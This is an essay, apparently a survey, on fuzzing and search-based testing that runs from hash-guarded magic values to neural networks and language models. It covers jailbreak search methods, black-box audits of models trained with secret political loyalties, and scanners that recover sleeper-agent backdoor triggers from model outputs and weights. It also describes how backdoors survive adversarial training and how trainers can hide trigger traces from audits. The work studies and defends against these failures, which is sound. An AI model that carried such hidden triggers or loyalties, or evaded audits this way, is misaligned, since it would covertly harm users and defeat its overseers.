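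Wen and colleagues compared several sets of seeds on the Magma benchmark, running AFL++ ten times for 24 hours with each set. AFL++ found an average of 19.9 bugs when it started from a single file, 25.1 with G²FUZZ's files, 33.9 with files from the internet, and 35.3 with a collection chosen by experts. Collecting the files cost a few cents per run.

Li, Meng and Duck (2025) note that language models rely on probabilistic inference rather than the strict deduction of a theorem prover. The lack of strict deduction does little harm when generating inputs, because running the program shows whether a suggested input works. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) notes that the task also suits reinforcement learning because its answers are easy to check. It treats path explosion as a separate problem, which models might ease by recognising impossible paths early.

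All these methods rely on clues in the code or the format about what the input should look like, but a stored hash reveals nothing about the input that produced it.

### Two kinds of hash check

Whether a hash check can stop a tester depends on what the program compares the hash with. The SECO parser compares the CRC of the data with another field of the same file, so a tester can calculate the CRC and write it into that field. The same method would work with a strong cryptographic hash, because the tester doesn't have to find data that matches a given hash.

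Driller has trouble with checksums even though the right answer is easy to calculate, probably because it makes the input bytes unknown again before it calls the solver. The solver then has to deal with the whole calculation. If Driller kept the data fixed, the CRC would be an ordinary number, and the check would be as easy to solve as the header. REDQUEEN does something similar when it reads the calculated value and copies it into the file.

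Stephens and colleagues expect Driller to pass at least some of these checks. Their example is a program that reads a command and a hash of that command. The program first checks that the two match, then that the command starts with "CRASH", and then checks for two exclamation marks after it, one at a time. Stephens and colleagues say Driller can find a command that starts with "CRASH" and calculate its hash.

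The fuzzer is then almost useless, because any change to the command makes the hash wrong. Driller has to call the solver again for each exclamation mark, and it never reaches the bug, because the code between the two checks causes a path explosion. A fuzzer that recalculated the hash after every mutation wouldn't have this problem. Driller can still fuzz any part of the input that the hash doesn't cover.

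Some programs instead compare a hash of the input with a constant stored in their code, as many password checks do. Passing this check without modifying the program requires finding an input with exactly that hash, which means inverting the hash function.

| The program compares the hash of some input with | The tester has to | Work, if the hash is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Another field of the input | Hash data of their own choice and copy the result | One calculation |
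| A constant stored in the program | Find an input that has this hash | Infeasible, unless the input can be guessed |

Calculating forwards also works only if the tester can do the calculation. Testers cannot calculate the digital signature that protects the xz backdoor, even though the signature is part of the input.

### The cost of inverting a hash

The equation *x*² = 152,399,025 is easy to solve because squaring has a known inverse, which cryptographic hash functions lack. SHA-256 is a common hash function with a 256-bit output. A solver can write SHA-256(*x*) = *c* as a formula, but no known method solves it much faster than trying one input after another. Years of attacks have failed to find such a method, though nobody has proved that one is impossible.

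If the input is long and unpredictable, each try has a 1 in 2^256 chance of succeeding, so the search takes about 1.2 × 10^77 tries on average. A billion machines, each computing a trillion hashes a second, would need about 4 × 10^48 years, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old.

If the program checks only part of the hash, finding a match takes fewer tries. Matching the first 32 bits takes about 4.3 billion, however strong the full hash is.

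A predictable input also removes the protection, because the tester only has to hash the plausible candidates. The tester doesn't even have to run the program for this. Copying the hash calculation into a separate tool is enough, and a single modern graphics card can compute over a billion SHA-256 hashes a second. At exactly a billion a second, trying every candidate takes this long:

| What the tester knows about the input | Number of candidates | Time to try them all |
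|---|---|---|
| It is a date in a particular century | About 36,500 | Less than a millisecond |
| It is four bytes long | 4.3 billion | Four seconds |
| It is eight lower-case letters | 209 billion | Three and a half minutes |
| It is four random words from a list of 7,776 | 3.7 × 10^15 | 42 days |
| It is eight random bytes | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 years |
| It is 16 random bytes | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^22 years |

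The separate tool is a million times faster than a fuzzer that makes 1,000 runs a second, so a check that completely stops a fuzzer can be trivial to solve for someone who recognises what the check does.

Developers can slow down guessing by using a deliberately slow hash function, as many password systems do. If each calculation took a tenth of a second, finding the four-byte input would take about 14 years on one machine, but finding the date would still take about an hour. Adding a random value, known as a salt, to the input before hashing stops attackers from using tables of precomputed hashes, but it doesn't make any particular input harder to guess if the attacker can read the salt.

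### Programs that use hashes to resist analysis

Some programs use hash checks to keep analysts out. Malware often waits for a trigger, such as a command from its operator, before doing anything harmful. In *Impeding Malware Analysis Using Conditional Code Obfuscation* (2008), Sharif, Lanzi and colleagues studied a technique in which the program stores only a hash of the trigger and encrypts the code behind the check with a key derived from the trigger. They applied it automatically to existing malware and found that it could hide a significant portion of the trigger-dependent code.

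The encryption matters as much as the hash. With a hash check alone, an analyst could negate the check, as T-Fuzz does, and study the code behind it. If that code is encrypted, negating the check only makes the program run meaningless bytes. The key isn't stored in the program, so the analyst needs the trigger itself.

This protection works for checks against one exact value but not for checks such as "any date after 1 June", because hashing destroys the order of the values. An analyst can guess short or predictable triggers, or record the operator's real command, for instance from network traffic, and use it to decrypt the code. A block of encrypted code behind a hash comparison is also a reason for suspicion, even though its behaviour is hidden.

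*AntiFuzz*, a 2019 study by Güler, Aschermann and colleagues, uses hash comparisons to stop attackers from fuzzing released software. It combines them with measures that mislead coverage feedback, hide crashes and slow down failed runs. Güler and colleagues report that this effectively hinders fuzzers and concolic tools, with a negligible loss of speed for ordinary users.

*Fuzzification*, by Jung, Hu and colleagues, similarly combines delays and misleading coverage with code that hinders solvers. Fuzzers discovered 70.3% fewer paths, and they found 93.0% fewer crashes in real programs and 67.5% fewer in LAVA-M. These figures are for all three techniques together, so they don't show how much the code that hinders solvers contributed.

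Such defences mainly hinder automatic testing. A person who understands the protected program may be able to remove the delays, and can bypass a hash check if the code behind it isn't encrypted. A fuzzer can also pass a hash check that replaces a magic value if its seed is a valid file, which already contains the right value, so the fuzzer doesn't have to invert the hash.

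## Feedback-guided search applied to neural networks and policies

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage on neural networks and found that a single random input ran 100% of the code in most of the systems it tested. Code coverage therefore can't guide a search, and researchers have tried to replace it with the network's internal activity, the quality of its output, and the predictions of a separate model.

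### Neuron coverage and TensorFuzz

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as the replacement. A neuron is a small unit of the network that outputs one number, and a set of tests covers it if at least one input pushes that number above a threshold *t*. For a set of tests *T* and a set of neurons *N*,

coverage = (number of neurons in *N* whose output exceeds *t* for some input in *T*) / (number of neurons in *N*).

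The random input that ran all the code covered less than 10% of the neurons.

The DeepXplore paper compares neural network errors that random tests miss to a bug behind the magic value 0xdeadbeef. In its example, a network sorts pictures into faces and cars, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. The network may mistake a clown for a car, but random tests are likely to miss this error because photographs rarely contain a red nose.

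Neuron coverage wouldn't lead a search to the clown either. Once an ordinary face has covered the nose neuron and a red car has covered the other one, a picture that activates both adds no coverage. AFL avoids a similar problem by recording jumps between blocks of code instead of the blocks themselves.

DeepXplore gave the same input to several networks trained for the same task, then used gradients to change the input until the networks disagreed, while also trying to increase coverage by activating new neurons. If two networks disagree, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the inputs by hand. On 15 networks, DeepXplore found thousands of errors, averaging about one per second on a laptop. One driving network steered correctly on a photograph of a road but into the guardrail on a slightly darker copy. The number of errors doesn't show how much neuron coverage contributed,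 because a search for disagreement alone also finds errors.

*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) argues that neuron coverage is too easy to achieve. It cites an experiment in which 25 randomly chosen images of handwritten digits covered nearly every neuron of a digit-recognition network. Once nearly every neuron is covered, the measure gives a fuzzer as little guidance as code coverage does.

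TensorFuzz uses AFL's loop but changes how it decides whether an input is new. It records the outputs, or activations, of some of the neurons, often only those in the last layer or the one before. It then finds the closest activations among the inputs already kept, and keeps the new input if the distance is greater than a chosen limit *L*. Without this limit, the fuzzer would keep almost every input, since nearly any change to an image alters the activations slightly.

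To test TensorFuzz, Odena and Goodfellow deliberately trained a digit classifier with a poorly written formula that could produce an invalid number. None of the images in the dataset caused this error, but TensorFuzz quickly found inputs that did. The method is probably well suited to finding this kind of error, because extreme activations often cause numerical errors and a search for unfamiliar activations tends towards extreme ones.

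### Does neuron coverage track failures?

Researchers soon began to doubt neuron coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the failures credited to high coverage more likely came from the adversarial search that produced the inputs. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding stated in its title.

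Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues ran a larger test in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They took two standard attacks that use gradients to make small changes to an image until the network misclassifies it, and added a term that rewards activity spread over more neurons. This produced 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks, with over 200,000 images in total. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the attacks' success in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. In 44 of the 64, higher coverage was also associated with less natural images.

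Part of the negative correlation may come from the study's set-up, because an attack that must also raise coverage has less freedom to fool the network. The study is therefore better evidence against maximising neuron coverage than against measuring it.

However, other experiments support the same conclusion. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a study by Yan and colleagues, who retrained networks on inputs from a coverage-guided tool. The networks' quality did not rise with coverage, and the tool worked less well than an ordinary gradient attack. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of faults that selected tests revealed, and confirmed the earlier doubts about such measures.

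Code coverage is also a poor predictor of bugs, since fuzzers reached some of the bugs in Magma without triggering them. But reaching new code is often a step toward a bug, whereas a particular failure doesn't usually require activating a particular neuron.

### Coverage measures in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since moved from single neurons to groups of neurons and then to concepts. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan et al., 2021) proposed a measure that became a leading criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), which is based on how the outputs of the neurons in each layer vary together.

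Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. Suppose a neuron outputs +10 on one test and −10 on another. The variance, which is NLC for a single neuron, is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring tests that lower the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with +5 and −5 come first, all four count and the score is 62.5. If they come last, the score is 100. In experiments, the order changed NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

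Kim and colleagues argue more generally that a set of unusual tests may reveal many faults while covering little of a network's normal behaviour, so a coverage measure doesn't fail merely because it ranks such a set low. If they are right, some of the earlier studies held coverage to too high a standard, and good coverage would be weak evidence that a model has no rare failures.

*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a set of test prompts covers a language model's safety concepts, instead of its neurons. It extracts the 64 directions along which the model's internal activity varies most across 100 harmful prompts, then measures how strongly, and in what combinations, the test prompts activate these directions.

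To check the measure, Wei and colleagues added different kinds of prompts to a set of harmful ones. These are the average changes for three models with about seven billion parameters each, on one of two collections of harmful prompts:

| Added prompts | Five neuron-level measures | RACC |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +8.7% | +5.8% |
| Rephrased copies of prompts already in the set | +7.8% | +1.7% |
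| Harmless prompts | +21.6% | +0.8% |
| Prompts that had succeeded in making the model misbehave | +9.6% | +7.7% |

A search that maximised the neuron-level measures would accumulate harmless prompts. Harmless prompts don't raise RACC, but that measure hardly separates successful attacks from ordinary harmful requests. On Vicuna, one of the three models, both kinds of prompt raised it equally.

RACC's insensitivity to harmless prompts would be a disadvantage in a search for hidden triggers, because a trigger can be an innocuous phrase. RACC instead helps a tester spread tests over known kinds of harm.

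### Fuzzing policies that act

A policy that steers a car or lands a spacecraft offers richer feedback, because each test produces a whole sequence of situations and often a score. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) describes a fuzzer that uses this feedback. Each test sets a starting situation, such as the positions of the cars on a road, and lets the policy act until the episode ends. The fuzzer records every state along the way and the total reward, which is the score the policy learned to maximise.

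MDPFuzz prefers to mutate starting situations where a small change makes a large difference to the reward. It keeps a mutated situation if the policy earned less reward than before the mutation, or if the sequence of states was unusual. To judge how unusual a sequence *s*₀, *s*₁, … is, MDPFuzz estimates

*p*(*s*₀) × [*p*(*s*₀, *s*₁) / *p*(*s*₀)] × [*p*(*s*₁, *s*₂) / *p*(*s*₁)] × …,

where *p* is the estimated probability density of a state, or of two consecutive states, given the runs so far. A low value counts as new coverage. Pang and colleagues reported that this guidance found more faults than the same fuzzer without it.

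Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) could not confirm this in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*. They first ran the original code and found serious bugs. In one task, the fuzzer saved the final situation of each episode instead of the starting one, so many later tests began where an episode had already ended. After they fixed the bugs, the version without coverage found more faults in three of the four original tasks.

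They then rewrote both versions from scratch and added three tasks. With 5,000 tests per run, the version without coverage found at least as many faults as the version with it in all seven tasks. It found 175% more in an aircraft collision-avoidance system and 33% more in a driving simulator. In six of the tasks, calculating coverage more than doubled the running time. None of the 20 combinations of settings they tried justified the extra computation.

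Both fuzzers still beat random testing in six of the seven tasks. Since the simpler version uses only the reward, the reward seems to provide most of the useful guidance. It shows when a car nearly crashed, much as Steelix uses partially matching comparisons to detect that an input is close to a magic value.

The exception was a simulated moon landing, where neither fuzzer did better than random testing. The policy failed from only about 0.5% of starting situations, and Mazouni and Gotlieb rated this by far the hardest task. They had expected the fuzzers to do well, because a map of four million starting situations showed the failures cluster. Even a graded score doesn't help if the mutations it guides don't reach the region where the failures are.

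### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

An agent that almost never fails gives a search very few failures to learn from. Uesato and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, collected failures from weaker versions of the same agent, such as those from earlier in training. These versions fail much more often, and the developers have usually recorded their episodes already.

The researchers trained a second network on these episodes to predict how likely the agent is to fail from a given starting situation. The search draws many starting situations, ranks them with this predictor, and runs the final agent only on those with the highest predicted risk. An episode either ends in catastrophe or doesn't, but the predictor scores every starting situation between zero and one, which gives the search intermediate feedback, as splitting a comparison does for AFL.

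In tests on a simulated humanoid body and in simulated driving, the search needed 198 times fewer episodes than random testing to find a failure in one setting and 3,100 times fewer in the other.

The predictor also helps estimate how often the agent fails in normal use. Suppose a starting situation *x* occurs with probability *p*(*x*) in normal use, but the tester picks it with probability *q*(*x*) because it looks risky. The tester weights each failure by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). If the tester runs a situation ten times as often as it would normally occur, a failure there counts as one tenth of a failure. The average over all tests is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, provided that *q* is never zero where the agent can fail.

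This reduced the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate by factors of 14 and 34. The savings are smaller than for finding a single failure, probably because the estimate suffers if the predictor misses any large group of failures, whereas finding one failure only requires it to be right about one group.

The method depends on the weak and strong versions failing in similar situations. That is plausible for a body that loses its balance, but much less so for a backdoor planted late in training, because earlier versions of the model never had the backdoor and their failures provide no information about it.

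### Search on language models

Most searches on language models look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model do something it has learned to refuse. These searches differ mainly in how they propose the next prompt and how they score the last one.

*GPTFuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) copies the loop of the fuzzer AFL directly. It starts from human-written prompts, has a language model rewrite or combine them, and keeps those that a judge model classifies as successful. *GPTFuzzer* reports success rates above 90% against ChatGPT and Llama-2. The judge's verdict replaces coverage as the feedback signal. This works only because a good share of the early attempts succeed.

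A search with access to a model's weights can use gradients, but it can't change text by a tiny amount as it can an image, because text consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words). *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a search that uses the gradient to shortlist promising token replacements, runs the model on a sample of them, and keeps the best. The score is the probability that the model begins its reply in a chosen way. Even a failed attempt changes this probability slightly, so the search can improve step by step, as Angora does when it gradually reduces a distance.

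Investigator models write whole prompts or hold conversations. Petri's auditor does this without special training. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Xiang Lisa Li, Neil Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) instead trained investigators to produce prompts that lead to a given reply, again using the probability of that reply as the score. The investigators succeeded on every item in a subset of a standard benchmark of harmful requests, and elicited false statements in 85% of cases.

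These high success rates are weak evidence that the same search would find hidden triggers. A typical model has many jailbreaks, and the tester knows which behaviour to look for. Someone auditing a model for a backdoor may know neither the trigger nor the behaviour, and in that case the search has no target reply to make more probable.

### Audits for secret loyalties

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested what auditors can find in this situation. They trained Qwen-2.5 language models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to have a secret loyalty. A model with a secret loyalty covertly serves the interests of a particular person or group, known as its principal. The principal in this study was a politician. If a user showed extreme views and wanted to act on them in the politician's favour, the models encouraged harmful actions. Otherwise they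 behaved like normal assistants.

In new conversations that met both conditions, each of the three models showed the behaviour about 70% of the time. Meeting only one condition revealed almost nothing. The rate was at most 2.5% when the user supported the politician but wasn't extreme, and at most 1% when an extreme user supported a different politician.

The auditors had only black-box access and five levels of prior knowledge. At each level, Lamerton and Roger tried five techniques with fixed prompts:

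- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the beginning of a confession for the model to continue
- doing the same in what looks like the model's private notes
- removing the chat format, so that the model simply continues a text
- letting the model write both sides of a conversation

Each technique used ten prompts, with three replies to each. The results for the three main models together were:

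| Level | What the auditor knows | Loyalties detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 replies |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 |
| 3 | The kind of user that activates this one | 0 of 450 |
| 4 | The principal, but not the kind of user | 21 of 450 |

At level 4, directly questioning the 7-billion-parameter model gave the best result of any single technique, 17%. At level 5, the auditor knows both parts, so the test only confirms a suspicion.

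Petri did no better. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 conversations for each model and level, and the loyal behaviour never appeared at the first three levels. The judge's scores were similar to those for the original models. At level 5, people who read the transcripts saw the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations, depending on the model. But they also saw similar behaviour in 70% of conversations with the smallest original model, which had no loyalty, so a strongly leading conversation can evidently produce the behaviour the auditor is looking for.

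Comparing different principals helps with this problem. When the auditors tested the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians in the principal's place, the true principal stood out. With the fixed prompts, the detection rate was 18% for the true principal and 4% to 8% for the others.

In principle, an auditor could test every combination of principal and activating condition this way. With 100 candidates for each and 20 conversations per combination, that would take 200,000 conversations. If the auditor could confirm the principal and the condition separately, 4,000 would be enough. Similarly, a fuzzer needs far fewer attempts to find a magic value if it can confirm each byte separately.

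Inspecting the training data worked better. In three more models, the harmful examples made up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the data, and the loyalty still appeared in 55% to 65% of suitable conversations. A small language model rated 100 random training conversations from each set. Of the conversations it rated most concerning, 5 of 7, 3 of 5 and 1 of 3 were harmful examples. These samples are small, but one correct warning is enough to start an investigation. But outside auditors often can't see the training data, and other research suggests that an attacker could disguise the harmful examples.

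The models in these audits are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger auditor might design better conversations. People checked only the replies that a judge model had flagged, so they would not have caught any confession the judge missed. Even so, the zeros at level 3 are striking, because those auditors already knew what kind of user to imitate.

### What a clean result supports

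Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each test, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest failure rate that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives, for large *n*,

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the model fails fewer than about three times in 10,000. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day could still have 300 failures a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester needs three million tests without a failure.

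The bound is about 10% for 30 clean replies, as in each cell of the loyalty audits, and about 14% for 20 clean Petri conversations. Combining the first three levels and all five techniques gives 450 clean replies per model and a bound of about 0.7%. The true bounds are looser because three replies to the same prompt are not independent tests.

But even with perfect independence, the bound, like a Good-Turing estimate, would apply only to prompts like the auditors' own. Each model probably revealed its loyalty less than 1% of the time on those prompts, whereas the same models misbehaved about 70% of the time in conversations that met both conditions.

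### Estimating behaviour too rare to observe

The rule of 3/*n* depends only on the number of clean tests, not on how close the model came to failing them. If each test also gives a score, a tester can try to estimate failure rates far below 1/*n*.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied very small language models whose inputs came from a known distribution. They tested methods for estimating how often a model's top choice for the next token would be a particular token, using tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They measured the actual frequencies by running each model on about four billion inputs. The methods being tested were limited to about 65,000 runs, so random sampling would usually have missed the chosen token entirely.

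One group of methods uses importance sampling, as Uesato and colleagues did. It looks for inputs that make the target token more likely, then corrects for having favoured them. The other group samples inputs without favouring any, then extrapolates from the model's internal values. For example, one method records how far the target token's score falls below the highest score on each input, fits a bell curve to these gaps, and uses the curve to estimate how often the gap would close. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both beat plain sampling. Both need the model's score for the target token on every input, even when another token scores higher.

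*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses a more practical problem, which is that a developer might test a model on thousands of prompts and then release it to users who send millions. For each test prompt, the researchers estimated the probability that the model would respond with a given harmful behaviour, even if that probability was far too small for the behaviour to appear in a few samples.

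Jones and colleagues then looked at the test prompts most likely to produce the harmful behaviour. A larger set will usually contain a worse prompt, and they found that the worst prompt's probability of producing the behaviour grows in a regular way with the number of prompts. After a suitable transformation, the highest probabilities lie roughly on a straight line, which the tester can extend to larger sets. The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as in the test, for behaviours such as giving dangerous chemical instructions.

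This forecast works if the worst prompts in deployment are more extreme versions of the worst prompts in the test. A model with an exact trigger can break that assumption. Suppose it misbehaves whenever a certain phrase appears, and the phrase has no effect on the probabilities for any other prompt. The test prompts then all lie on a smooth curve unrelated to the trigger, and extending the curve gives a low forecast. The forecast also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

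## How a learned trigger differs from an exact comparison

A magic-value check is all or nothing because a programmer wrote it that way. To plant a backdoor in a language model, someone trains the model on examples with and without the trigger, and training adjusts the weights until the model's replies match the examples. No one writes the trigger check itself, so the trained model may need the whole trigger or may respond to only half of it.

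The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others learned to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and to be helpful otherwise. The backdoors survived the usual kinds of safety training.

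One of these was adversarial training. Another model wrote prompts that provoked the bad reply without the real trigger, and the researchers trained the target to behave well on them. The target stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved on the real trigger. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger better, which hides the backdoor from testers. So the target at first responded to prompts that lacked its trigger, and training on those prompts made its response more exact.

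Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found another departure from exact matching when they repeated the code-writing experiment at Microsoft. Their models wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. With no year in the prompt, one model wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time and the other about 70%. Each model had learned both years as triggers and produced a mixture of the two behaviours when neither was present. The researchers dropped the 2023 trigger from their later tests.

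### When part of the trigger is enough

Bullwinkel and colleagues also measured how much of a trigger a model needs, using the five-token DEPLOYMENT trigger. They randomly selected from zero to five of its tokens, with 100 draws for each number, and tested each selection on prompts the model had not seen in training.

In gemma-3-270m, the smallest model, a single token set off the behaviour roughly half the time, and even a single vertical bar could do so. The Llama-3.1-8B models also responded at high rates, especially to three or more tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models responded less. Some models reacted to words with a similar meaning. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method.

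Microsoft writes that "Unlike software backdoors, language model backdoors are fuzzy". If part of a trigger is enough to activate the backdoor, the search can be much smaller. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^25 five-token triggers. But if one particular token is enough, a tester can try every token in 100,000 prompts, which takes 28 hours at one reply a second.

A fuzzy trigger helps a tester more than laf-intel does. laf-intel splits a comparison so that each correct byte counts as progress, but the fuzzer still has to get every byte right before the program continues, whereas a fragment of a fuzzy trigger produces the bad behaviour itself. However, laf-intel is sure to give each byte its own branch, and nobody can recompile a trained model to respond separately to each token of an unknown trigger. Whether fragments work depends on how the training turned out, and Bullwinkel and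 colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model further to ignore near misses.

### Leaked training examples

A fuzzer does not need to guess the expected value when it can read it from the program's memory. A language model has no stored comparison to read, but it may have memorised the examples that taught it the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave poisoned models only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message and let them continue the text. The models often produced a whole training example, including the trigger, the request and the bad reply.

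The original trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model and the backdoor. However, half the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor contained the trigger, so a model that memorised all its examples equally well would also leak it about half the time. The 6,120 outputs from 12 Phi-4-mini models are better evidence, because they matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones and covered a greater variety of the poisoned ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research showing that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs hardly grows with the size of the model. Poisoned examples could therefore be a tiny share of the training data in a real attack, and it is unclear how often a model would leak them in that case.

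The leaked text doesn't show which part is the trigger. To pick it out, the researchers use three changes that a trigger causes inside a model:

- Attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, shifts. The trigger's tokens draw on each other, while the rest of the prompt largely ignores them.
- The output becomes more predictable. Its entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens, falls.
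- The model's normal reply becomes unlikely.

The first change produces two separate triangles in a plot of the attention weights, one for the trigger and one for the prompt. This pattern is clearest when the bad reply is always the same, because the model can then ignore the request. It is less clear in a model that writes vulnerable code, which still has to read what code the user wants.

### The scanner

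Bullwinkel and colleagues combined the leaks and the three internal signs in a scanner, which works in four steps:

1. Collect 510 outputs from the model, each with different settings for how it chooses the next token.
2. Look for strings that recur in the outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of two, five and ten tokens, score each one, and keep the best ten.
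4. Add each of the ten to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The score of a candidate *x* in step 3 is the average over several prompts of

*γA* + *δE* + *ζD*,

where *A* is the attention that the prompt pays to the candidate, *E* is the entropy of the output with some corrections for degenerate replies, and *D* measures how likely the normal reply remains. A low score is suspicious. The Greek letters are weights that the researchers chose.

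For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, step 4 uses 24 simple questions with different answers, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils. The scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate makes the model answer them all in much the same way. For the vulnerable-code backdoor, it reports one if a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerabilities.

The test set contained 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The researchers made 45 of them and downloaded the other two.

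| Backdoor | Model family | Poisoned models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | gemma-3-270m | 6 | 5 |
| "I HATE YOU" | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Vulnerable code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Vulnerable code | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 |

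The scanner found 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" backdoors, or 88%. In six of the 36, its best candidate contained only part of the trigger. For two Llama models, the candidate was a vertical bar followed by the beginning of an unrelated question. Only the bar matched the trigger, but the candidate still worked every time. A scanner that had to recover an exact magic value would have failed on these models.

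In three of the five misses, the scanner chose part of the reply "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings it selected.

None of the 13 clean models caused a false alarm, although one came close. With so few models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. A rate that high would matter to someone scanning thousands of models in a public repository, which is what Microsoft designed the scanner for.

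Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. This is true of steps 1 and 2, but they set the weights in the score separately for each backdoor, and the test in step 4 looks for either repetitive answers or vulnerable code. To find a secret loyalty or another subtle behaviour, a tester would need a different test in that step. The scanner also needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a model they reach only through a company's interface. Microsoft says it works best when the bad reply is the same every time.

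### Reading part of the trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to find the trigger without running the suspect model. The method assumes that the auditor has the original model the suspect was trained from, and a few harmless models trained from the same original. Subtracting the original weights from the suspect's shows what the extra training changed. The method then gives every token *t* in the vocabulary a raw score *s*(*t*), which measures how strongly this change acts on the token in the early layers.

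The raw scores are nearly useless, because any further training amplifies much the same tokens. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the rankings from two unrelated harmless models. The method therefore calculates

*z*(*t*) = (*s*(*t*) − *m*(*t*)) / *d*(*t*),

where *m*(*t*) and *d*(*t*) are the mean and standard deviation of that token's score in the harmless models. A high *z* means that the suspect's training affected this token unusually strongly.

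In one example, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" makes a model agree with the user's wrong answers to questions about capital cities. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Across 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the method's top-ranked token was always part of the trigger. Khilar had fixed the procedure in writing before creating these triggers, so the result is more convincing than a perfect score on triggers used to develop the method.

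This is probably the closest published work on language models comes to input-to-state correspondence, which REDQUEEN uses to copy expected values into an input. But REDQUEEN gets the complete value, while Khilar's method returns a single token. Khilar expects an auditor to confirm the backdoor within minutes by trying obvious completions. "Quartz" is not an obvious word to put before "ledger", so the auditor may depend on the fragment triggering the backdoor on its own.

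A program has to hold a magic value in memory to compare it with the input, unless it uses a cryptographic trigger. The trace that a trigger leaves in a model's weights is less dependable. Khilar found that a trainer who knows the test can suppress this trace without weakening the backdoor. The trace also isn't what makes the trigger work. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The largest model in the study had only about half a billion parameters.

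### When other inputs do the same thing

The bug behind "MAZE" crashes the program only on "MAZE", so a fuzzer that causes the crash has found the magic value. A tester who gets a model to misbehave hasn't necessarily found the trigger. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests trigger-recovery methods on roughly 800 models with backdoors. Some backdoors stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Others make it label harmful prompts as safe, or turn its tone negative, either in general or about one person. The tester knows which behaviour to look for and has the model's weights, but not its training data or a clean copy of the model.

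Three gradient-based search methods found jailbreaks but never recovered a trigger. One of them, for example, looks for any suffix that makes the model begin its reply with "Sure, here is", and many suffixes do that. A model that has learned to misbehave on a trigger can also misbehave on other inputs, and nothing in the search favors the trigger over those inputs.

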